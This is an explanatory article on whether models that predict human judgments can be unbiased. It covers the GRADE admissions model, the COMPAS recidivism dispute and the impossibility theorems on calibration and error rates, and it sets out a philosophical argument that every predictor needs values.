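# Can a model that predicts human judgment be unbiased?

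## What it means to predict a judgment without bias

A model of human judgment is a computer program that estimates what a person or group would decide about a case, such as what grade a teacher would give an essay or whether a committee would admit a student. Developers usually build one by machine learning, in which a program finds patterns linking many past cases to the decisions people made about them. Institutions use such models to save time and make decisions more consistent. But past decisions reflect people's prejudices as well as their standards, and a program that fits the decisions closely will tend to reproduce both. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers disagree over whether such a model can be unbiased, and much of the disagreement is over what "unbiased" means.

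### A model of an admissions panel

In 2013 the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began using GRADE, a program that predicted which PhD applicants the admissions committee would accept. In *GRADE*, Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) describe converting each of 1,467 applications from the previous four years into 427 numbers, which covered grades, test scores, universities attended, research area and the wording of recommendation letters. They then fitted a logistic regression to these numbers, a standard formula that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. GRADE scored 588 new files. Committee members had to fully review only the files in the middle of the ranking, and they quickly checked those at the top and bottom. The developers estimated that this cut reviewing time by 74 percent.

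The *target* is the quantity that developers train a model to predict, which in this example is the committee's decision. The *label* is the recorded value of the target for one case, such as "admitted" or "rejected" in an applicant's file. The *construct* is what one wants to know, and the target stands in for it. For a PhD program, the construct is something like promise as a researcher, which no database records.

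The target and the construct differed at Texas because the committee considered how many new students the faculty wanted in each field. Applicants in machine learning and robotics had lower chances because so many good ones applied, so a rejection in those fields was weaker evidence of low ability than a rejection elsewhere. *Label bias* is a systematic gap between label and construct that differs between groups. Here the groups are research fields and the gap is fairly harmless, but label bias is more serious when the groups are sexes or ethnic groups.

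The *base rate* is the share of a group for whom the target is positive. The Texas committee admitted 92 of its 588 applicants, a base rate of 15.6 percent. A *risk score* is the predicted probability, from 0 to 1, that a case is positive. People use the term even when the positive outcome is welcome, as admission is here. To turn scores into yes-or-no predictions, someone has to pick a cutoff. The table shows what the results could look like, using invented round numbers for a program of about the same size.

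| | Panel admits | Panel rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts "admit" | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Model predicts "reject" | 40 | 480 | 520 |
| Total | 100 | 500 | 600 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of truly negative cases that the model predicts as positive, here 20 of 500, or 4 percent. The *false negative rate* is the share of truly positive cases that it predicts as negative, here 40 of 100, or 40 percent. The *positive predictive value* is the share of predicted positives that are truly positive, here 60 of 80, or 75 percent. The model is right in 540 of 600 cases, or 90 percent, but a program that rejected everybody would be right in 83 percent. GRADE was right in 87.1 percent of cases, compared with 84.4 percent for rejecting everybody, and Waters and Miikkulainen warn against reading much into its accuracy. GRADE's strength was finding hopeless applications. It could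 identify about half of the applicants whom the committee would reject, with almost no false rejections.

"True" and "false" in such a table mean only agreement or disagreement with the panel. The 20 false positives may include a gifted researcher the panel overlooked, and the 480 correct rejections may include people the panel rejected for bad reasons.

To test a model for fairness, analysts compute these figures separately for each group. *Calibration within groups* holds when, in every group, a share *r* of the people with score *r* turn out positive. For example, the panel admits 30 percent of the women who score 0.3 and 30 percent of the men who score 0.3. *Equal error rates*, also called equalized odds, hold when the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same in every group. When base rates differ between groups, only a perfect model can have both properties.

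### Four things called bias

In statistics, the bias of an estimate is its average over many samples minus the true value. If the panel would admit 20 percent of applicants from small colleges and the model keeps giving them a 10 percent chance, the model has *statistical bias*. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, trace such errors to faulty measurement and to training samples that do not represent the population.

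*Inductive bias* is a neutral technical term for the assumptions that let a learner go beyond its data. Two formulas can fit all 1,467 old files equally well and still disagree about the next one, so the choice between them has to rest on something other than the files. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, credits the computer scientist Tom Mitchell with the concept and compares it to how people see a flat shaded disc as a bump or a hollow by assuming that light comes from above. GRADE's developers assumed that features add up and that few of them matter, and they built in a penalty that set all but 58 of the 427 weights to zero. Such a penalty also pulls the remaining weights toward zero. This adds a little statistical bias but makes predictions on new files steadier, which can make the model better overall.

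Most people use "bias" to mean *social bias*, an unjustified tendency to treat people worse because of their group. Johnson gives two examples. One evaluator rejects a female mathematics applicant because he believes women are bad at abstract reasoning. Another professes equality but still finds the same applicant "less suitable".

Finally, people call a model biased when it has been shaped by *non-epistemic values*, which aim at something other than truth, such as moral, political or financial values. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) describes two of the main ways such values enter a model, through the choice of target and the choice of how to measure success. At Texas, they also entered through the choice of cutoffs. GRADE scored 413 of the 588 files as likely rejections, and reviewers gave these only a quick check unless they disagreed with the score. A higher cutoff would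 have saved more faculty hours but raised the chance of missing a strong student. Philosophers of science call this *inductive risk*, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a conclusion. Choosing a cutoff requires deciding how many faculty hours it is worth spending to avoid overlooking a strong student, which data about applicants cannot settle.

A model can have no statistical bias and still reproduce social bias. Suppose a panel admits 30 percent of the men with a certain record and 20 percent of the women with the same record, solely because of their sex. A model that scores those men 0.3 and those women 0.2 is exactly right on average and calibrated in both groups, but it reproduces all of the panel's prejudice. Training on more files from the same panel would only make the model reproduce that prejudice more exactly.

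A program used to select applicants at St George's Hospital Medical School in London reproduced bias in the school's existing selection process, as Lowry and Macpherson (1988) recount in an editorial, *A Blot on the Profession*. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, studied how his colleagues chose whom to interview and wrote the program to do the same, partly hoping to remove inconsistencies. He adjusted it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90 to 95 percent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. It inferred race from surname and place of birth, and it lowered the chances of women and of ethnic minorities whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview for this reason alone. According to the editorial, the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system". The high correlation does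 not show that the program had zero statistical bias, because its scores could still have been too high or too low on average. But the fault that the Commission for Racial Equality found was one the program had copied accurately from the selectors. The school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its procedures, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1988).

GRADE looks better in this respect, but its developers concluded too much from that. When they gave the program each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin, it assigned all three zero weight, and they concluded that the department's decisions rested on academic merit. However, the penalty drops any feature that adds little to the prediction once the others are included. The model kept the past admission record of the applicant's last university, with one of the highest weights, and universities differ in the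 demographics of their students. Johnson calls this the proxy problem, in which a seemingly innocuous feature stands in for a sensitive one. The zero weights therefore don't show that the committee was fair, since an unfair one could produce them too. The department dropped GRADE in 2020. In a statement preserved in the AI Incident Database, it cited a "potential to encode bias" but reported no finding that GRADE had done so.

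### Judgments and outcomes

Predicting whether a panel would admit an applicant is different from predicting whether she would graduate, even when a model makes both predictions from the same file. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes these two uses of machine learning. In the first, developers try to replicate the informal judgments people have made. In the second, they look for whatever predicts an outcome they care about, such as college grades, and base decisions on that.

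In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (Lira, Gardner and colleagues, 2023), admissions officers read 3,131 short application essays and marked which of seven qualities, such as leadership or perseverance, each one showed. The researchers then trained language models to reproduce the marks. The marks of two officers who had read the same essay correlated at only 0.28 on average, while the models' scores correlated with the officers' marks at 0.60. The models can agree with officers better than the officers agree with each other because each officer's reading has its own quirks, and a model fitted to many readings averages them out and keeps what the officers have in common.

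The officers' shared judgment may or may not be worth keeping. In this study, the marks had almost no relation to applicants' demographics, except that women were rated as more concerned with helping others. But the scores were weak predictors of who would graduate within six years. The usual measure is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen graduate above a randomly chosen non-graduate, so random guessing gets 0.5. Scores from the models of the officers' judgment reached 0.568, and a model that the researchers trained to predict graduation reached 0.626. The gap shows that a model can match its judges well and still predict little about what happens to the students. It doesn't prove that the officers judged badly, because nobody had asked them to forecast graduation.

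The graduation forecast can be checked against a registrar's record, which doesn't depend on what an admissions officer thought of the essay. A forecast of the panel's decision can only be checked against that decision. If all nine members of a committee undervalue the same kind of applicant, a model that undervalues them equally counts as perfectly accurate, and its error rate won't reveal the bias. Bringing in a second panel only adds more judges, who could share the bias. Virginia Tech's current practice has the same limitation. According to the university's *FAQs* (2025), one human and one AI reader now score each application essay, and a second human steps in when the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. This procedure will catch an AI reader that strays from the human one, but not a mistake that both make.

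Using outcomes as labels also has problems. A university learns whether a student graduates only if it admits her, so it has no graduation records for the applicants it rejected. Mitchell and colleagues call this the problem of selective labels. The Texas committee produced a label for each of its 588 applicants, but at most 92 of them could have a graduation record there. Many outcomes also depend on human decisions, such as the grades teachers give and the arrests police officers make. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that many attempts to predict a seemingly objective target actually reproduce human judgment.

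Developers also cannot avoid the judges' biases by asking only factual questions. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label the same item differently when asked about its factual features than when asked whether it breaks a rule that depends on those features. A model trained on the factual labels therefore mispredicts the judgments. To predict judgments, developers have to collect judgments, along with any biases they contain.

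A program has to learn from the Texas committee's past decisions to predict its next ones. Some of what GRADE learned from them was plainly useful, such as the weight the faculty gave to letters that discussed research, but fairness may require ignoring other parts. Each label records only a yes or no, so it doesn't show how much of the decision came from the committee's standards and how much from its prejudices. Separating the two requires information or principles from outside those decisions, and there is no agreement on which to use.

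There are four main positions on whether a predictor can be unbiased. Johnson and the philosopher Louise Antony hold that all learning from evidence needs assumptions the evidence does not supply, and those who extend the argument to values conclude that no predictor can be free of bias in every sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only one of the statistical tests that fairness requires, so a calibrated model may pass even if its error rates differ between groups. Deborah Hellman holds that even an accurate prediction can wrong people by carrying an earlier injustice forward, which gives decision makers a reason to correct for it. Fazelpour and Danks start from the view that a model is biased only relative to some standard, so one must first state what the model is supposed to do.

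## The theorems on calibration and equal error rates

Statistical tests of fairness became a public issue in 2016, in a dispute over a program that helps American courts judge whether a defendant will commit another crime. Journalists found that its error rates differed sharply between Black and white defendants. The company that sells it replied that its predictions were equally reliable for both groups. Both sides had calculated correctly from the same records, and researchers soon proved that an imperfect program cannot pass both tests when the groups' base rates of reoffending differ.

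### The COMPAS dispute

The program is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), from the company Northpointe. Its scores depend on 137 questions, answered either by the defendant or from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores are ranks, not probabilities, so calibration here can only mean that people with the same score are arrested again at the same rate in each group.

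ProPublica's *Machine Bias* compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with what happened to them over the next two years. In one example, an 18-year-old Black woman with a juvenile record, who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, scored 8. A 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery, who had shoplifted some tools, scored 3. Two years later, he was in prison for a new theft and she had no new charges. One such pair proves little, because a program that is wrong about a third of the time will produce many of them, including some with the races reversed.

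The totals matter more, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives them. The reporters counted a medium or high score as a prediction of "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as a positive case.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
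| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest as higher risk (45 percent), compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest (23 percent). The false negative rate was higher for white defendants. COMPAS had rated 48 percent of the white defendants who did have a new arrest as low risk, compared with 28 percent of the Black defendants who did. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

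Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains that the company argued COMPAS had *predictive parity*, meaning that its positive predictive value was the same for both groups. ProPublica's own table roughly supports this, since 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with a higher-risk rating had a new arrest. If anything, the rating slightly understated the risk for Black defendants.

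Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made a similar case in September 2016 in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, which reanalyzed 5,278 of the cases. In the high-risk category, 73 percent of white and 75 percent of Black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53 and 56 percent in the medium category and 29 and 35 percent in the low one. The program also ranked people about equally well in both groups. Given two defendants of the same race, only one of whom was arrested again, it gave that defendant the higher score about 70 percent of the time, whether the two were Black or white. Adding race to score, age and sex did not significantly improve the prediction. In the researchers' view, differing rearrest rates "describe the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system, not assessment bias".

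They also objected that Northpointe had developed the scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial, and that ProPublica had made the false positive rates look large by counting medium scores along with high ones as positive predictions. The first point is a fair criticism of Broward County's use of the program, but it doesn't affect the error rates ProPublica calculated. The second doesn't help COMPAS much. When Flores and colleagues counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 5 percent for white defendants and 14 percent for Black defendants. The gap is smaller in percentage points, but the Black rate is nearly three times the white rate instead of twice.

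Both sides could be right because they divided the same number by different totals. The 805 Black defendants with a higher-risk rating and no new arrest are 45 percent of all Black defendants with no new arrest, which was ProPublica's figure. They are also 37 percent of all Black defendants with a higher-risk rating. The matching figure for white defendants is 41 percent, so white defendants did slightly worse on this second measure. The two measures are easy to mix up. ProPublica's table has a row headed "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", which could describe either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate with the second denominator, the number of people predicted positive, although the theorems require the first.

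Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing error in ProPublica's data had inflated the share of defendants with a new arrest from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The base rates and positive predictive values in the table are therefore inaccurate. The disparity that ProPublica reported remains after the correction, because the false positive and false negative rates hardly change. Each is a share of people with the same outcome, so it doesn't depend on how common that outcome is.

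### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that four of the quantities in the table are tied together. Once three of them are fixed, so is the fourth. Let *p* be a group's base rate, FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV its positive predictive value. Then

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

The formula follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, *pN* are positive, and the model correctly identifies a share 1−FNR of them, so there are *pN*(1−FNR) true positives. A share PPV of the predicted positives are true and the rest are false, so there are (1−PPV)/PPV false positives for every true one. Multiplying this ratio by the number of true positives gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the number of negatives, (1−*p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out.

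Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with base rates of 50 percent in A and 25 percent in B. In both groups, the model has a positive predictive value of 80 percent and a false negative rate of 20 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 500 | 250 |
| Positives the model catches (80%) | 400 | 200 |
| All predicted positives | 500 | 250 |
| False positives | 100 | 50 |
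| Negatives | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

A person in group A who is truly negative is three times as likely to get a false positive as one in group B, even though a positive prediction is right 80 percent of the time in both groups and the model misses the same share of positives in each. The difference comes entirely from the factor *p*/(1−*p*), which is 1 for group A and one third for group B. Group A has more true positives, so it also has more false positives, and they fall on a smaller number of negatives.

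A developer could require equal error rates instead. Suppose the model catches 80 percent of positives and wrongly flags 20 percent of negatives in both groups. Group A's figures stay as they were. In group B the model now flags 200 positives and 150 negatives, so its positive predictive value falls to 57 percent. A positive prediction is then much weaker evidence that someone is actually positive in group B than in group A.

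The remaining option is to keep the positive predictive value at 80 percent and lower group A's false positive rate to group B's 6.7 percent. By the formula, the model would then have to miss 73 percent of the positives in group A, compared with 20 percent in group B. Chouldechova did the same calculation for COMPAS. If its positive predictive value were the same for Black and white defendants, and its false positive rate for Black defendants fell to the rate for white defendants, its false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28 percent to around 70 percent.

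Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, illustrate this with invented parole records. They start with 500 women who fail on parole and 500 who succeed, and an algorithm that misclassifies 40 percent of each group. Its predictions of failure and its predictions of success are each wrong 40 percent of the time. For the men, they double the number who fail and change nothing else. The false positive and false negative rates stay at 40 percent, but predictions of failure are now wrong only 25 percent of the time and predictions of success are wrong 57 percent of the time. They then retune the algorithm so that a prediction of success is as reliable for men as for women, which cuts the men's false negative rate to 20 percent, half the women's.

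The identity allows an exception when the positive predictive value is 100 percent, because the middle factor is then zero, and so is the false positive rate in every group. A model whose positive predictions are always correct could therefore have equal error rates and equal positive predictive values even if it missed half of the positives in each group. Its negative predictions would still differ in reliability. With base rates of 50 percent in group A and 25 percent in group B, a third of the people it predicted negative in group A would turn out positive, compared with a seventh in group B. When base rates differ, only a perfect model can have equal error rates and make both kinds of prediction equally reliable across groups.

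The formula also shows how much of the COMPAS gap came from base rates. In ProPublica's data, the factor *p*/(1−*p*) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If the other two factors had been equal, the Black false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72 percent of the Black defendants who were arrested again and only 52 percent of the white ones. Its higher positive predictive value for Black defendants partly offset this difference. The difference in base rates made some disparity unavoidable, but did not by itself determine the disparity ProPublica found.

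Chouldechova found that differences in criminal record did not fully explain the gap in false positives. Among defendants who had no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offenses and seriousness of the charge. The identity holds in any subset of the data, so if the groups' base rates differ among people with similar records, their error rates or predictive values will differ too.

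The effect of such a gap depends on what officials do with the scores. Chouldechova considered a simple rule that gives a long sentence to everyone rated higher risk and a short one to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentence differs between groups by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the long and short sentences. If that difference were a year, the COMPAS figures imply that Black defendants with no new arrest would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants with none, and Black defendants with a new arrest would serve 2.4 months more than white defendants with one. If a high score instead brought help, such as a place in a treatment program, the same gap would mean more help for Black defendants.

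Chouldechova concluded that developers can choose which of three measures to let differ between groups: false negative rates, false positive rates, or positive predictive values. Letting only one of the error rates differ tends to help some people at others' expense, for instance by sparing those who would not reoffend while widening the gap in error rates between groups among those who would. She thought letting positive predictive values differ may be preferable in some cases. One way to do this is to set a different cutoff for each group, but an official would then be holding people to different standards because of their group.

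### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no predictions, and predictive parity is not quite the same as calibration. Suppose a calibrated model gives two scores above the cutoff, 0.6 and 0.9. If most of the flagged people in one group have a 0.9 and most in the other have a 0.6, the positive predictive values will differ even though every score means the same thing in both groups. A separate result covers the scores themselves. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, start from three conditions. One is calibration within groups, and the other two concern average scores:

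- *Balance for the negative class*: the average score of people who are truly negative is the same in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class*: the average score of people who are truly positive is the same in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores that can take any value from 0 to 1. There are good reasons to want both calibration and balance. If scores are not calibrated within groups, the same score stands for a different risk in a Black defendant than in a white one, so a judge has an incentive to treat them differently. If the negative class is not balanced, people who will never reoffend get higher scores in one group than in the other, although they have, as Kleinberg and colleagues put it, "done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

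The theorem is that a model can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The proof starts with one group of *N* people, *μ* of whom are positive. If *n* people in the group have the same score *r*, their scores add up to *rn*, and by calibration *rn* of them are positive. The sum of the scores therefore equals the number of positives at every value of *r*, so the whole group's scores add up to *μ*.

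Now let *x* be the average score of the group's negatives and *y* the average score of its positives. The *N*−*μ* negatives contribute (*N*−*μ*)*x* to the total and the *μ* positives contribute *μy*, so

(N−μ)x + μy = μ

Dividing by *N* and writing *p* for the base rate *μ*/*N* gives (1−*p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to

x = [p/(1−p)] × (1−y)

Every calibrated model satisfies this equation in every group that contains both positives and negatives. Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, *p*/(1−*p*) differs too, and multiplying the two different values by the same 1−*y* gives the same *x* only if 1−*y* is zero. So *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every positive must score exactly 1 and every negative exactly 0, which is perfect prediction.

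With base rates of 50 and 25 percent, the equation becomes *x* = 1−*y* in group A and *x* = (1−*y*)/3 in group B. If positives average 0.7 in both groups, negatives must average 0.3 in group A and 0.1 in group B. A more accurate model would lower both averages for negatives, but group A's would still be three times group B's as long as positives have the same average in both groups.

More data about the same features would not help resolve the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the exact share of positives among people with any given set of features is already known, so the conflict remains even for a model with no statistical bias. Information that separates the positives from the negatives more sharply would help, but the conflict would disappear only if the separation were complete.

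The other exception is equal base rates. If 30 percent of each group is positive, a model can give everyone a score of 0.3. That model is calibrated and balanced, but it can't distinguish between people. More useful models may also meet both conditions, but equal base rates don't guarantee it. Suppose half of each group is positive, and the model gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1 in one group but only 0.6 and 0.4 in the other, because it has less informative data on the second group. Both sets of scores can be calibrated, but with a cutoff of 0.5, the error rates are 10 percent in the first group and 40 percent in the second. A company whose model has unequal error rates therefore cannot simply cite the theorem in its defense, since the cause may be poor data about one group. That explanation is less likely for COMPAS, which ranked Black and white defendants about equally well.

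Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If a model comes close to meeting all three conditions, then either the base rates are close or prediction is close to perfect. Morgan and Pass (2019), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, point out that the theorem's bound on how far a model can be from both of these cases grows with the square root of the permitted violation. The square root of a small fraction is much larger than the fraction itself, so the bound doesn't rule out small violations alongside a noticeable difference in base rates. Morgan and Pass prove a tighter bound for somewhat different definitions. Researchers have also directly measured the size of the conflict in real data.

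The theorem rules out calibrated scores with balanced averages. Summaries often miss that it does not rule out calibrated scores that give equal error rates at one particular cutoff. The earlier example with equal error rates shows how this can happen. In group A, the model flagged 500 people, of whom 400 were positive, and 100 of the other 500 were positive. In group B, it flagged 350 people, of whom 200 were positive, and 50 of the other 650 were positive. If each person's score is the share of positives among the flagged or unflagged people in their group, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2 in group A and about 0.57 and 0.08 in group B. All four scores are calibrated, a cutoff of 0.5 separates the flagged people from the rest in both groups, and both error rates are 20 percent in each group.

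However, positives now have an average score of 0.68 in group A and 0.47 in group B, so the scores are not balanced. The positive predictive values are 80 percent in group A and 57 percent in group B, so a yes prediction is less reliable in group B. Calibration and equal error rates are incompatible for an imperfect model when both tests apply to the same output, whether scores or yes-or-no predictions. An institution that tests its scores for calibration and its decisions for equal error rates can sometimes pass both tests.

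### Demographic parity

A third common test is *demographic parity*, also called statistical parity. It requires the model to predict "positive" for the same share of each group or, for scores, to give each group the same average. An admissions model would meet it if it predicted admission for the same percentage of men and women. Unlike the other two tests, it doesn't depend on who is truly positive. Chouldechova notes that it suits employment and admissions, where the law may require similar acceptance rates, but she finds it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

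When base rates differ, demographic parity conflicts with each of the other two tests. If a group's scores are calibrated, they add up to its number of positives, so its average score equals its base rate. Groups with different base rates therefore have different average scores. Even a perfect model fails demographic parity here, because it predicts that exactly 50 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B are positive.

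The conflict with equal error rates is a little weaker. The share of a group that a model flags is *p*(1−FNR) + (1−*p*)FPR, where the first term counts true positives and the second counts false positives. With error rates of 20 percent, the model flags 50 percent of group A and 35 percent of group B. If the error rates are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the shares can match only when 1−FNR equals FPR, so that the model flags the same share of positives as of negatives. Flipping a coin for each person would pass both tests, but the result wouldn't depend on whether the person is positive.

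| Tests | Can a model pass both when base rates differ? |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity and calibration | Never |
| Demographic parity and equal error rates | Only if its predictions are unrelated to the outcome |
| Calibration and equal error rates | Only if its predictions are perfect |

These results again assume that both tests apply to the same output. For yes-or-no predictions, calibration means that positive predictions are equally reliable in every group, and so are negative predictions. The results also assume a target with only two values. With three or more values, such as letter grades for an essay, demographic parity and the counterpart of equal error rates can sometimes both hold even though the grades differ between groups and the predictions are informative.

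When two groups have equal base rates, a model can pass all three tests by giving everyone the base rate as their score. Whether an institution faces a conflict therefore depends partly on how it defines its target. Two groups may differ in the share of people with a new arrest for any offense but not in the share with a new arrest for a violent offense, or the reverse.

### What the theorems leave open

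The proofs don't depend on how COMPAS works, which Northpointe has kept largely secret. They use only the numbers of people with each score and each outcome, so they apply to a neural network, a points table or a guess. Kleinberg and colleagues write that any assignment of risk scores is open to these criticisms, whether it comes from an algorithm or "a system of human decision-makers". A judge who detains some defendants as dangerous and releases others is making yes-or-no predictions. If base rates differ between groups and she makes mistakes, her predictions will also fail at least one of the tests.

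Replacing an algorithm with a judge therefore doesn't avoid the conflict, though it may hide it. Judges rarely write down probabilities, so nobody can check directly whether a judge's "70 percent" means the same thing for Black and white defendants. Berk and colleagues ask whether police officers, judges and parole boards would meet the standard of calibration, and suggest that it may be more reasonable to require only that a program do better than current practice. Chouldechova, like Flores and colleagues, cites a large literature in which statistical tools predict more accurately than professionals. Greater accuracy doesn't settle whether a tool is fair, but it is a reason to compare the tool with the people it would replace as well as with an ideal.

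Morgan and Pass studied a decision maker who sees both the predictions of a program with equal error rates and each person's group. In the running example, a positive prediction means an 80 percent chance for someone in group A and a 57 percent chance for someone in group B. A judge who wants to detain people with a risk above 70 percent would do best to detain the person from group A and release the person from group B, although the program gave them the same rating. Morgan and Pass prove that, outside versions of the two familiar exceptions, either the program treats the groups differently or a rational user has reason to do so. They assume that the user cares only about outcomes. A judge who obeys a rule against considering race could ignore the difference, but her decisions would be less accurate by her own standard.

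The theorems also take the labels as given. COMPAS's base rates measure new arrests, but courts want to know about new crimes, and Chouldechova warns that the two may differ. She cites FBI statistics showing that police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, both the base rates and the error rates in ProPublica's table are distorted. The identity still holds exactly for the recorded arrests, but it may not describe what the defendants did.

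When the target is a panel's decision, base rates can differ between groups because the judges are prejudiced, as with the panel described earlier that admits 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women with the same record. If an imperfect model of its decisions is calibrated and gives admitted men and admitted women the same average score, rejected men will average about 1.7 times the score of rejected women. The theorem makes this disparity inevitable, but only because the panel discriminated. If the panel had treated the two groups alike, their base rates would have been equal, and calibration would not have conflicted with equal average scores. A disparity is therefore not acceptable just because it is unavoidable given the labels.

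The theorems cannot establish which of the tests, if any, measures fairness. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend how to resolve the conflict. Morgan and Pass regard calibration as a form of accuracy more than a form of fairness. On that view, only ProPublica's test was about fairness, so ProPublica and Northpointe were not offering rival definitions of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a more general objection from Green and Hu, who argue that calling a clash between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". They deny that failing one of these tests is always unfair, without disputing the proofs. Hedden would agree with them about equal error rates.

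## The view that every predictor needs values

The proofs about calibration and error rates apply to finished predictions, however someone arrived at them. An older argument from the philosophy of science concerns how anyone gets from past cases to a prediction at all. It has four steps:

1. Past cases always fit many conflicting conclusions about new cases.
2. A learner therefore has to bring in assumptions that the cases do not supply.
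3. Choosing among assumptions draws on non-epistemic values, such as moral or political ones.
4. So no predictor is free of values.

Johnson gives a full version of this view for machine learning in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024). She cites a 2018 survey in which 40 percent of people thought that computer programs can make decisions free from human bias. Johnson sets aside prejudiced data and engineers under pressure to make money, and argues that even a "superhuman engineer" could not build a value-free program. Few people who study machine learning dispute that prejudiced data and commercial pressure can bring values into a program, but her claim about the superhuman engineer is harder to establish.

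### Why data are not enough

Philosophers call the problem in the first step *underdetermination*, because the evidence does not determine the conclusion. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. The example can be adapted to a program that predicts an admissions panel's decisions. Suppose each file records only three yes-or-no facts about the applicant: high grades, research experience and a strong letter of recommendation. There are then eight kinds of file. The panel treats files of the same kind alike, and the program has seen its decisions on six kinds.

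| High grades | Research | Strong letter | Panel's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Reject |
| No | No | Yes | Reject |
| No | Yes | No | Reject |
| Yes | No | No | Reject |
| No | Yes | Yes | Admit |
| Yes | No | Yes | Admit |
| Yes | Yes | No | Not yet seen |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet seen |

There are four ways to fill in the last two rows, and for each there is a rule that matches all six known decisions.

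| Rule | Grades and research, no strong letter | All three strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Admit anyone with at least two strengths | Admit | Admit |
| Admit anyone with a strong letter and at least one other strength | Reject | Admit |
| Admit anyone with exactly two strengths | Admit | Reject |
| Admit anyone with a strong letter and exactly one other strength | Reject | Reject |

The last two rules look silly only because people already know something about admissions panels. Whichever rule the program adopts, it will be right about both new kinds of file if the panel follows the same rule, about one of them if the panel follows either of two other rules, and about neither if the panel follows the remaining one. Averaged over the four possibilities, it gets one of the two right, the same as a program that always predicts "reject" or one that tosses a coin.

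In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this result, the *no-free-lunch theorems*. If a learning algorithm is trained on only some of the possible cases, its error on the unseen cases, averaged over every possible relation between features and labels with equal weight, is always one half. Half of these relations give an unseen case a positive label and half give it a negative one, so any prediction is wrong half the time. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Even cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several methods on held-back data and keeping the best, would be no more justified than keeping the worst.

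Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion because it depends on the equal weights. If the four possibilities in the example are equally likely, the panel's decisions on six kinds of file provide no information about the other two. Anyone who starts from equal weights has therefore assumed that learning is impossible, and Wolpert gives no good reason to assume it. They defend a weaker result, that any algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. In one textbook version, the training data cover at most half of the possible cases. Every algorithm then has some task on which its expected error is at least 25 percent, although another algorithm would make no errors.

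The weaker result is enough for the argument's second step. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), Tom Mitchell had already argued that a program needs an inductive bias to generalize. A program with no such bias keeps every rule that fits the data and lets the rules vote. In the example, two of the four rules admit each new kind of file and two reject it, so every vote is a tie and the program can only repeat decisions it has already seen.

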